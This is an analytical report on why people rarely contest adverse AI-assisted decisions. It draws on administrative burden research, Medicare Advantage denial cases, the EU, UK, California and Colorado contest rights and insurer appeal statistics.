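# How learning, compliance and psychological costs erode people's ability to contest AI decisions

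## The right to contest an AI decision and the three costs of using it

The right to contest an AI decision entitles a person to ask an organisation to review, and where necessary change, a decision that an artificial intelligence (AI) system made or helped to make about them. It matters most for adverse decisions, which deny, reduce, end or worsen something a person sought or had, such as a loan, a job, a welfare benefit or medical cover. Various laws and contracts grant the right, but few of the people who have it use it. Research on administrative burden, which began with welfare claims, may explain why. People face learning costs in finding out about the right, compliance costs in doing the paperwork and psychological costs in bearing the strain. Any of these can end a challenge long before a reviewer reads it.

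Contesting a decision means asking for a review after it has been made, through a complaint, an appeal or a request for human review. In a human review, a person with authority to change the outcome takes a fresh look at the case. Opting out means refusing in advance to let an organisation use an automated system on you or your data. A job applicant who asks an employer not to run a video interview through scoring software is opting out, while one who asks the employer to reconsider a rejection is contesting. In both cases the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or guide decisions about people.

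### From notice to remedy

Dolores Millam fell and broke her leg in the summer of 2020. After surgery, she entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August with a doctor's order to stay off the leg for at least six weeks. UnitedHealthcare insured her through Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. An algorithm the insurer used predicted a stay of 15 days, until about 18 August. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported her case in March 2023, in an article that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints.

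A couple of days after that date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, Millam and her daughter, Holly Hennessy, received notice that the insurer had stopped paying. They could easily see that the decision might be wrong, because Millam could put no weight on her left leg, staff moved her with a harness lift, and she needed help around the clock. The algorithm's role was much harder to see. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who gives Medicare patients free help, told Ross and Herman that she often finds the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth company behind a widely used prediction tool, replied that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

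Hennessy estimates that she made 100 phone calls to learn why payment had stopped and where her mother could go. Medicare has five stages of appeal. The insurer hears the first, and an outside body called a quality improvement organization hears the second. Millam lost both. The third meant a hearing before a judge, months of delay and a lot of paperwork. During her calls Hennessy had heard of the Greater Wisconsin Agency on Aging Resources, which gives older people legal help, and it took the case. Millam went home in late October owing almost $40,000. A few days later Hennessy attended the hearing by video from the side of the road, during a drive to Florida. On 25 November the judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason for its refusal and should pay in full.

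A challenge of this kind has seven steps: learning about the decision, seeing that it may be wrong, deciding to act, filing, waiting, going through review and getting a remedy. Millam completed all seven with the help of a determined daughter and a lucky phone call. Journalists and lawyers mostly meet people who persisted, so her victory is a poor guide to how challenges usually end.

Other patients also appealed, with different results. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* (2023) describes Judith Sullivan, who could walk only a few feet with help when UnitedHealthcare ended her nursing home cover. She stayed 18 more days, at a cost of $10,406.36, and lost two appeals. She then lost before a judge, although the insurer sent nobody to the hearing. Ken Drost, an 87-year-old recovering from hip surgery, also lost twice, but his insurer agreed to pay his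 $2,624 bill just as his third hearing was about to start. A patient who had given up after the second refusal would not have benefited from that decision.

Waiting allegedly harmed Carol Clemens. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) recounts her story as the plaintiffs tell it in a class action against UnitedHealth Group. On 28 December 2023, ten days after Clemens entered a nursing facility, her insurer refused to pay for a longer stay. She could not eat solid food, walk unaided or speak more than a few words at a time. She appealed immediately, and the insurer turned her down a day later. With no one to pay for her care there, she went home on 3 January, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. These are allegations, but according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026), the suit has survived a serious attempt to stop it, and UnitedHealth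 has had to hand over internal information.

### Learning, compliance and psychological costs

*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) gave the field its standard framework. Earlier research had treated red tape, welfare stigma and low take-up (people not getting what they are entitled to) separately. The paper brought them together by focusing on the costs to individuals of dealing with the state. Herd and Moynihan developed the framework in a 2018 book, and *Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes, Michener and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller version. The right-hand column below applies the framework to challenges to AI decisions.

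| Cost | When a person claims a benefit | When a person contests a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply | Finding out that a right to review exists, whether it applies, how to use it and why the decision went the way it did |
| Compliance | Forms, documents, fees, travel, responses to officials' demands | Forms, records that rebut the decision, legal help, hearings, deadlines |
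| Psychological | Stigma, loss of autonomy, frustration, worry about the outcome | The same, together with the sting of a refusal and a sense that objecting is futile |

Compliance costs that look trivial on paper can involve hours of travel. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer, drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for a spinal injection. In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve 13 services in advance, including his injection. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Curry arrived in February to learn that he now needed approval, and drove back about a month later for the injection. The two round trips took ten hours. His clinic then wanted him to make a third visit, which Curry described as a trip to fill in a piece of paper, and he has not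 gone.

The three costs overlap, and one can increase another. Frustration with forms is a psychological cost, and a person who cannot work out what a notice means will spend longer on the reply. Moynihan and colleagues found the evidence on take-up strongest for compliance costs and weaker for psychological ones, partly because the two are hard to separate in studies. For example, a shorter form saves the applicant time and also removes some intrusive questions.

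They also argue that the level of burden is often a political choice. Their case study follows Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, under three governors of Wisconsin. Tommy Thompson's administration shortened the application form and accepted applications by phone and post. Jim Doyle's administration put the process online and, on one occasion, automatically enrolled people whom state data suggested were eligible. Scott Walker's administration moved to charge a processing fee for renewals and to double the waiting period after a missed premium from six months to a year. Few of these changes drew wide political debate, because each could be seen as a technical adjustment. The paper calls this "hidden politics". It draws on 24 interviews and a large body of state documents, which show that the changes matched each governor's stated aims,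 and it infers from this that the changes in burden were deliberate. That inference is reasonable for one programme in one state, but it does not establish that every burden is intended, and Herd and colleagues allow that burdens also arise from indifference and ordinary dysfunction.

People differ greatly in how well they can handle these burdens. Herd and colleagues list education, money, health, time, a flexible job, a reliable phone and internet connection, and friends who know the system as things that help. They call it a Catch-22 that the people who most need a service often have the least of these. Some economists instead defend certain burdens as useful "ordeals" that deter people with weak claims. The nursing home cases support the Catch-22 view, at least for illness. Millam had memory problems and Clemens could barely speak, so the condition that made each refusal doubtful also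 made it hard to fight.

### Burden and sludge

The term "administrative burden" is neutral. Moynihan and colleagues assume that burdens often serve legitimate purposes, since an agency has to tell eligible applicants from ineligible ones. Scholars use "red tape" only for rules without a legitimate purpose. That term also focuses on the rules themselves, whereas burden, as Moynihan put it in an interview with Thomhave, is about how people experience them.

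Sludge is excessive or unjustified friction that makes a desirable action harder. An insurer imposes a burden when it asks for a doctor's letter before reversing a refusal. The burden becomes sludge if the insurer already has the letter and insists on a second copy by post. In practice, the term is used more loosely. Sunstein (2018), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, counts as sludge many of the 9.78 billion hours of paperwork that the US government imposed in 2015, but grants that sludge can protect privacy, ration benefits and give officials useful information. Sunstein finds these defences much weaker in practice than in principle and recommends routine "sludge audits" for public and private institutions. Madsen, Mikkelsen and Moynihan (2020), in *Burdens, Sludge, Ordeals, Red Tape, Oh My!*, wrote a guide to the four terms because researchers had begun to confuse them. Anyone can measure the burden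 of an appeal procedure by asking what it demands of the person, but to show that the burden is sludge, they must also know what the procedure achieves.

### When a challenge is worth the trouble

A simple rule turns the framework into a prediction. A person contests a decision when

p × V > L + C + S

where p is the chance of reversal as the person believes it to be, V is what a reversal would be worth to them, and L, C and S are the learning, compliance and psychological costs, all in the same units.

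The three costs fall at different times. Much of the learning cost comes first, before the person has a sound idea of p or V, and someone who never discovers the right to a review never makes the comparison. Compliance costs are spread over the process. At each new demand the person weighs what remains to be done, so a request for more records can lead them to drop a challenge that looked worthwhile on the first day. Psychological costs may begin when the decision letter arrives and last until the ruling.

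Suppose reversing a decision is worth $2,000 and the three costs of contesting it total $500. Contesting is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of success above 25%. If the true chance is 60%, a well-informed person expects a benefit of $1,200 and contests. A person who believes the chance is 20% expects only $400 and does not. This pessimism lowers the expected benefit by $800, so it works like a cost, with the same effect as charging the well-informed person an $800 filing fee. It is distinct from the distress of pursuing a case one expects to lose, which belongs under S. The remedy also differs, since a deployer could correct the belief by publishing how often challenges succeed.

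Under the rule, small errors are the least worth contesting. If contesting still costs $500, a $600 error is worth contesting only for someone at least 83% sure of winning.

Delay can make winning an appeal worth less. Millam's family kept her in the nursing home, so a late ruling could still cancel a debt, but a patient who goes home, as Clemens did, cannot recover the missed weeks of therapy. Chris Comfort, chief operating officer of a palliative care hospital in New York, told Ross and Herman that appeals for dying patients can last up to two and a half years, so that "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary". Public programmes also have long waits. According to Herd and colleagues, applicants for US Social Security disability benefits in 2020 waited five to six months on average for a first decision and, if they appealed a refusal, about four more for a reconsideration.

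Few people calculate like this, and Moynihan and colleagues warn against reading their talk of costs as a claim that people do. People misjudge probabilities, prefer things as they are and give too much weight to the present. All three habits discourage challenges, because a challenge takes work now for an uncertain gain months later, while doing nothing leaves the refusal in place. But social psychologists have found that people care about fair treatment at least as much as results, so a hearing may be worth having even for someone who expects to lose. The rule is best used to identify which part of the calculation a given obstacle affects and what would offset it.

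The obstacles also multiply. Imagine, with invented figures, that a deployer wrongly refuses 1,000 people.

| Stage | Share who get through | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | | 1,000 |
| Understand the notice | 60% | 600 |
| Decide to act | 50% | 300 |
| Finish filing | 70% | 210 |
| Win | 60% | 126 |

No single stage looks disastrous, but 874 errors stand. Reviewers leave 84 of them uncorrected, and the other 790 never reach a reviewer. The appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people contest, is 21% here. The reversal rate, the share of contested decisions that reviewers change at least partly in the person's favour, is 60%. On its own, the reversal rate would make the system seem better at catching mistakes than it is. Faultless reviewers would raise the number of corrections from 126 to 210, and so would a notice that everybody understood. If instead everyone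 who understood the current notice acted, the total would be 252. These figures assume that the other shares stay fixed, but they might not. People who respond only because the notice is clearer could be more hesitant than the rest and drop out later.

### How far evidence from benefit claims carries over

Most research on burden concerns people who apply for something. A person who contests a decision has already been refused, and may take the refusal as a sign that the case is weak, which lowers p before they see any form. The opponent also holds much of the evidence. Hospital staff told Ross and Herman that when they asked insurers to explain algorithm-guided denials, the insurers often answered that the information was proprietary. KFF Health News found that the notices Sullivan and Drost received from two different insurers shared identical passages. Neither notice mentioned the conditions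 that made it hard for the patient to manage at home. Both stated that a medical director had reviewed the case, but did not give the director's name or specialty. That kind of review is part of the original decision and does not replace human review afterwards.

Deadlines also matter more when contesting a decision than when applying for a benefit. Someone who delays a benefit application can often apply next month and lose some payments, whereas a right to appeal usually expires. The organization using the AI may also be a private firm, such as a bank or an employer, and the Wisconsin study's explanation that burdens reflect what elected politicians want does not fit such firms. Herd and colleagues point to profit instead. They give the example of subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel, and note that private insurers within Medicare sometimes have an incentive to make benefits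 inaccessible.

People contesting a decision have some advantages over people claiming a benefit. Many people who miss out on a benefit have never heard of it, while a refused applicant at least knows what they asked for and usually knows they were refused. Results from benefit programmes could therefore overstate some obstacles to contesting and understate others, so it helps to sort findings by how directly they concern contesting AI decisions.

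This report grades evidence by how close it is to the subject, regardless of the quality of the research. Direct evidence concerns people contesting AI decisions. Near evidence concerns people contesting other decisions, including those a human made with a model's advice. Analogous evidence comes from other procedures, such as benefit claims. The Medicare Advantage appeals count as near evidence because UnitedHealthcare maintains that medical staff make every final refusal. If the plaintiffs in the class action prove that software made the decisions instead, the appeals would become direct evidence. Curry's drives are analogous evidence even though AI helps run the programme, because he was seeking approval and had no refusal to contest. The Wisconsin study is also analogous. A randomised trial of reminder letters about a tax credit can show cause and effect with some confidence but still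 leave open whether a rejected borrower would respond in the same way. Millam's appeal is much closer to the question, though it is a single case.

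## What current laws require a person to do to get a review

The law that gives people a right to contest a decision also determines whether they learn that software was involved, whether they receive reasons automatically, and how many requests they must make before anyone looks at the case again. The table compares five laws: Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law; Article 86 of the EU's AI Act; the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025; California's rules on automated decision-making technology; and Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189. The last two take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Colorado column relies partly on draft rules from August 2026.

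| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision? | Yes, in privacy information | Yes, under a separate duty on deployers | Yes, in privacy information | Yes, by the time the business collects the data | Yes, though a public notice can be enough |
| Reasons afterwards? | On request | On request | Information about the decision, with more on request | On request | Sent within 30 days |
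| Must the person ask for review? | Yes | No right to review | Yes | Yes, if the business offers appeals | Yes |
| Organisation's time limit | One month, or three in complex cases | None stated | One month, or three in complex cases | 15 business days to act on an opt-out | 10 days to acknowledge, 45 to finish |
| Who reviews? | A person at the organisation | Nobody | A person at the organisation | A person who can overturn the decision | A trained person who can override the decision |
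| Can someone else act? | A non-profit can complain to regulators and courts | Not addressed | A non-profit can complain to regulators and courts | An agent with signed permission, for opt-outs | A legal guardian |

None of the five laws automatically sends a refusal to a further reviewer, so a person with a right to review has to ask for it. Neither Article 22 nor Colorado's August draft sets a deadline for asking, which is more generous than most appeal systems. In practice, though, the person often has to ask before the landlord lets the flat to somebody else or the employer fills the job.

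### Decisions that involve both software and people

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If an employee genuinely makes the final choice, Article 22 does not apply, however much the employee relied on the software.

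The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, which it could not give because SCHUFA held the information. The ruling helps applicants, but a refused borrower may need to pursue a company they have never dealt with.

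The UK has kept a similar threshold but relaxed its restriction on automated decisions. The 2025 Act replaced Article 22 in UK law with new articles that generally permit significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where the organisation uses sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". The Act also requires organisations to make it easier to complain about their use of data, for example with an electronic form, and to acknowledge complaints within 30 days.

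California's threshold is also high. The rules apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Many organisations also fall outside the rules, which cover only businesses that have annual revenue of at least roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing it. An applicant can rarely check whether these conditions are met.

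Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits, and covers tools that only guide or assist a decision, provided they "materially influence" it. This means that the tool's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. Unlike California's law, it also covers insurance and essential government services. As passed by the Colorado General Assembly, the law excludes calculators, spell-checkers and tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A caseworker who refuses a claim after reading a faulty AI summary might therefore owe the claimant no notice.

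Dolores Millam's nursing home case illustrates the difference. If medical staff make every final refusal, as UnitedHealthcare maintains, and do a real review, a refusal like hers would not meet the European, UK or Californian tests. It could still meet Colorado's, since an algorithm can influence a decision that a doctor signs. (Federal rules govern Medicare appeals, so this is only an illustration.)

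### Explanations under EU law

Under the GDPR, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision before they contest it. The Court of Justice clarified what that explanation must include in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated check rated the customer a poor credit risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

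The customer won a ruling that is useful to everyone else, but only after going to Austria's data protection authority, two Austrian courts and the Court of Justice. Hardly anyone who weighed going through all that against the value of a €10 phone contract would have done it.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when the decision was not fully automated. It applies when a deployer relies on the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Most uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits count as high-risk. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 gives no right to have the decision reconsidered, so the person has to use the explanation to seek a review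 under another law, such as a national rule on benefit appeals.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending both laws in its digital omnibus package. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also let a company call automation necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, so what they must do to get a review would stay the same, but companies could automate more decisions.

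The Commission's proposal affects Article 86 mainly through timing. It would leave the article's start date at 2 August 2026, as the AI Act originally set it. But for the systems that Article 86 covers, it would postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, and the deployer's duty to tell people about them, until as late as December 2027. Someone who asked for an explanation in the meantime could be told that no system yet counts as high-risk in law.

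### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

Under California's rules, a business can either let people opt out in advance and decide their cases by some other process, or use the system on everyone and offer an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result. The business's choice determines when a person has to act. People have to opt out before anything has gone wrong, when many see little reason to bother. With an appeal, only those who receive an adverse decision have to make an effort, but by then they have already lost something.

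The business must explain the arrangement in a notice before it uses the system. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the notice must also cover the kinds of personal information that affect the output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, and what any human does. If the business offers appeals, the notice must tell people how to file one. People can also ask afterwards how the system processed their information and what output it produced, but asking does not itself start a review.

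In California, a business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal for a hiring or admission decision if it uses an automated system solely to assess someone's ability to perform, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A similar exception covers the allocation of work and pay. To show that a system discriminates unlawfully, a rejected applicant would need data on many other applicants. Job seekers, who may face automated screening dozens of times in one search, could therefore lack an opt-out or appeal they expected to have.

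### From notice to correction to review in Colorado

Colorado's AI law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, replaced a broader one that the state passed in 2024 but never put into effect. The new law requires the state's attorney general to write detailed rules. One aim of those rules, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, is to give people an "effective, non-burdensome way" to exercise their rights.

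The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives the example of a landlord who charges a tenant two months' rent as a deposit instead of one, after software scored the tenant 82 out of 100 for risk of property damage based on rental history and credit score. Within 30 days, the landlord would have to send a written disclosure of the decision, the software's role, the score and the main reasons. "Internal standards" would be too vague a reason. The disclosure would also have to explain the tenant's rights and link directly to a page for using them.

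The tenant can then ask for all the personal data behind the decision. If the file wrongly records damage at a previous flat, the tenant can have the entry corrected and ask for reconsideration. The landlord must then run the decision again with accurate data and send the result. The landlord may ask for documents but has to explain why they are necessary. If the entry came from somebody other than the tenant, and the landlord has nothing to support it, the tenant's word is enough. This last rule could save people a lot of work, because it is often hard to prove that something never happened.

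Now suppose every entry is accurate, but the tenant thinks 82 is a ridiculous score for someone who has never broken anything. Colorado's right to correct does not help them because, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, it covers facts and excludes opinions, predictions, scores and protected evaluations. There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, since a prediction cannot be checked against a record the way an address can. But it means the tenant can see the number that cost them a month's rent and still have no right to change it, so they have to ask for human review.

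The law guarantees human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The draft lists seven factors for judging this:

- the type of review
- the size of the harm
- whether the harm can be reversed
- the value of looking at the original evidence
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

No factor is decisive, and a deployer that refuses a review must produce specific evidence. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, such as when a company refuses to renew a lease. The deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

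The tenant with the large deposit is in a weaker position, because the sum is smaller and the landlord could refund it. Under the commercial reasonableness test, people may have the weakest right to a review when their losses are small, which is also when contesting is least worthwhile.

A tenant who makes each request immediately could still wait 120 days after the decision for an answer. If the disclosure arrives on day 30, the landlord has 45 days to respond to a request for the data, then another 45 to respond to a request for human review. Asking for the review as soon as the disclosure arrives would cut the maximum to 75 days, but the tenant would have to make the argument without seeing the data. The draft tells deployers to suspend the adverse decision during correction or review "where possible", which would matter a great deal to someone facing the end of a lease.

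### What counts as a meaningful review

Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a human review is meaningful if it could change the outcome. Whenever feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer needs training and enough knowledge of the subject, and managers may not steer the result or retaliate. The reviewer may not use automated decision-making technology to help with the review. The reply must give reasons specific to the evidence in the case, so a general description of how the software works would not be enough.

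The reviewer also has to choose the right kind of review, as the draft's two lease examples show. In the first, the software counted violations of the rental agreement but had no record that an investigation had cleared the tenant. Running the software again would repeat the mistake, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence. In the second, the data are correct and the tenant has a spotless record, but the software still predicts that the tenant will not pay. The reviewer should then examine the software itself, and if the company cannot fix it, a person must decide the case from scratch.

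A third example involves a much less demanding review. A shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. This may be proportionate for a store card, but it shows how little a "meaningful" review can involve, because software can work as intended and still be wrong about a particular person.

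Many of the draft's provisions reduce compliance costs. Deployers must offer at least two ways to submit a request, at any hour, and one must be online if they have a website or app. They may not make anyone open a new account. If they want a notarised statement of identity, they must pay for it. A form with more links or steps than necessary could break the rules. People can also use the same form to request data, corrections and human review, so they don't have to work out which right they need before they start.

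The draft does less for people who depend on someone else. It allows requests from the person affected or from a guardian with legal authority to act for them, and does not mention other helpers. Under a strict reading, a relative such as Millam's daughter could find the form and write the request but might not be able to submit it in her own name.

### Objections from business and from privacy advocates

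Colorado revised the draft rules on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained that the rules conflicted with existing laws and gave them too little time to comply. Privacy advocates thought the rules would let companies escape responsibility.

The complaint about time is understandable. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), which represents lenders, warned that businesses could have two months or less between the final rules and the starting date to recruit or train reviewers, give them access to the evidence and set up systems to track requests. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months after publication, or for staged dates. Crenshaw (2026) acknowledges in the Chamber's letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft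 Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". But that promise is not binding, and the state had published no estimate of what compliance would cost. Rushed preparation could also hurt applicants if companies meet the deadline with reviewers who lack the time and knowledge to disagree with the software.

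The Chamber's most interesting objection is to the October draft's test for whether software influenced a decision. The draft presumed influence if the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, so employers would have less reason to pay for careful recruiters. Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and the employer can record what was on the recruiter's screen and how long the recruiter spent on the file, while a rejected applicant can't know either.

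The Chamber also wants the law to exclude tools that apply fixed, human-set cut-offs, because these tools exercise no discretion. But they still give the wrong answer when the income figure is wrong. The August draft would cover, for example, a charity that refuses a home buyer's grant application because software finds the applicant's income above a $75,000 limit. If the Chamber's exclusion covered that tool, this law would no longer require the charity to tell the applicant which income figure it had used.

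Some other disagreements are about who should trace the data. The October draft required deployers to name each source of personal data, including the sources their vendors used. A deployer that did not hold the data had 15 days to give the person a list of every third party that did, with instructions for contacting each one. The Chamber called this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and asked that deployers disclose only categories of sources. It also wanted them to be able to withhold final scores, which it said could expose proprietary models and help fraudsters. These concerns are real, but applicants would still need the information. An applicant who learns only that an error came from "public records" must find out which ones before asking anyone to fix it.

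The Chamber says that the law requires only a trained human reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the October draft went further. The underlying disagreement is over whether the state should specify only the reviewer's powers or also how to conduct the review.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) raised the opposite worry from the beginning. In July, EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the state to use the rules to close loopholes in the law itself. In October, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that companies could use some provisions to evade their responsibilities. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

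Each deployer initially decides whether its own tool materially influenced a decision. If it wrongly decides that the tool did not, it sends no disclosure, and the person has no reason to suspect that a right existed. The October draft also let deployers rebut the presumption of influence by showing that they had consistently applied a hard cut-off. A deployer can refuse human review as commercially unreasonable, and the person cannot see the budgets or staffing records needed to test that claim. The August draft also lets a deployer withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it is doing so, whereas under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, disputed secrets go to an independent authority.

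EPIC's worry is harder to reconcile with other parts of the August draft, under which a deployer breaks the rules if it cannot explain how its tool influenced a decision. The attorney general also has limited room to go further, because the legislature wrote the commercial reasonableness limit into the law. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) identified a different gap. If a decision falls under only one of two overlapping laws, the person could lose an explanation, an opt-out or an appeal that the other would have provided. Even a well-informed applicant would struggle to work that out.

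### Adopted rules and suspended enforcement

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November but that they are not yet final. The main time limits from August remain: 30 days for the disclosure, 10 days to acknowledge a request for human review and 45 days to complete it. AI still may not assist in the review. Deployers have 15 days to answer requests for more information.

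The state did not give the Chamber what it wanted on the question of influence. In the adopted text, as Staney quotes it, the presumption applies when a tool produces a score, rank or recommendation about someone and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker had the time, authority and expertise to analyse other substantial information, and did so. A decision that went against the software's output also counts in the employer's favour. An employer whose manager simply hired the top name on a ranked list could not rebut the presumption.

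For now the state cannot enforce any of this. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US government joined the case on xAI's side. In April the two sides agreed to a pause, which the court approved without ruling on the law's validity. *Minute Order* (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations of the 2024 law or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request, so the deadline is 17 December if 19 November counts as final adoption.

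The order protects companies from investigation and punishment for violations during this period, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). To enforce the law against a violation on 1 January, the state would need a ruling by 17 December, the last day xAI could file under that timetable. Companies that ignore requests in early January will therefore almost certainly face no state penalty under this law, even if the court later upholds it.

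The person affected cannot enforce the law either. Staney notes that only the attorney general can do so, that companies have 60 days to fix a violation, and that individuals gain no new right to sue. Until the court rules and the 14 days pass, a tenant whose landlord ignores a request for human review will have a legal right to an answer, but nobody will be able to enforce that right under this law.

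## How many denials are appealed and what the figures show

California's and Colorado's rules have yet to take effect, so nobody can count how often people use them. But US health insurers have reported denials and appeals to the federal government for years, and they increasingly use AI to process requests for care. Their figures cover millions of decisions and show how often denials lead to appeals and how often those appeals succeed.

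These figures are indirect evidence about AI decisions, because the published data do not separate denials that AI helped to make from those that staff made unaided. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Doctors and hospitals also file many of the appeals on their patients' behalf, and the data do not show what share. The appeal rate therefore measures how often anyone contested a denial, and patients acting alone presumably do so less often.

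### Medicare Advantage in 2024

Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need prior authorization, meaning their insurer's approval in advance, for some kinds of care, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing home. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) analysed what insurers reported to the government about these requests.

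Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024. They approved 48.7 million in full and denied the other 4.1 million, or 7.7%, in whole or in part. An insurer that approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions, for example, has partly denied the request. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or roughly 470,000, and did not challenge the other 3.6 million. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions they reconsidered, or roughly 380,000.

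Appeal and reversal rates varied widely between insurers. Members of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan or their doctors appealed only 1.6% of denials, compared with 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser also had the lowest reversal rate, at 51.0%, and Centene had the highest, at 95.5%. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated group of doctors. Its doctors may know in advance what the plan will approve, or they may be less willing to challenge it. We can't tell which from the data, because insurers do not report which services they denied or why.

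### Three markets in 2025

A newer federal rule requires insurers in several markets to publish their figures on their own websites. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (KFF, 2026) collects the first year of results from the largest insurers. Besides Medicare Advantage, the results cover Medicaid managed care, in which private insurers run Medicaid plans for the states, and the Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance through HealthCare.gov.

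| Market | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed | Range between insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | 40% to more than 90% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | 22% to 81% |
| Marketplace | 18% | 43% | 16% to 54% |

The reversal rate for Medicare Advantage appeals was 80.7% in 2024 and 67% in 2025, but this doesn't show that insurers became much tougher, because KFF calculated the two figures differently. The 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and comes from six large insurers with 69% of the market's members. Under official guidance, insurers should also combine all levels of appeal in the 2025 figure, including outside reviews, whereas the 2024 figure covers only appeals to the insurer.

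The averaging method also affects the result. Insurers have to publish percentages but not the number of appeals behind them, so KFF weighted each percentage by the insurer's membership. Suppose two insurers have equal membership, and one reverses 900 of 1,000 appealed denials while the other reverses 40 of 100. Together they reversed 940 of 1,100, or 85%, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. An insurer with few appeals and a low reversal rate therefore pulls the average down sharply. Kaiser may have had this effect, since it reversed 40% of appealed denials in 2025 and had very few appeals for its size the year before.

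Comparisons between the three markets are also risky because their members differ in age and health and need different services. Medicare Advantage insurers may reverse more denials because an outside body automatically reviews those they uphold.

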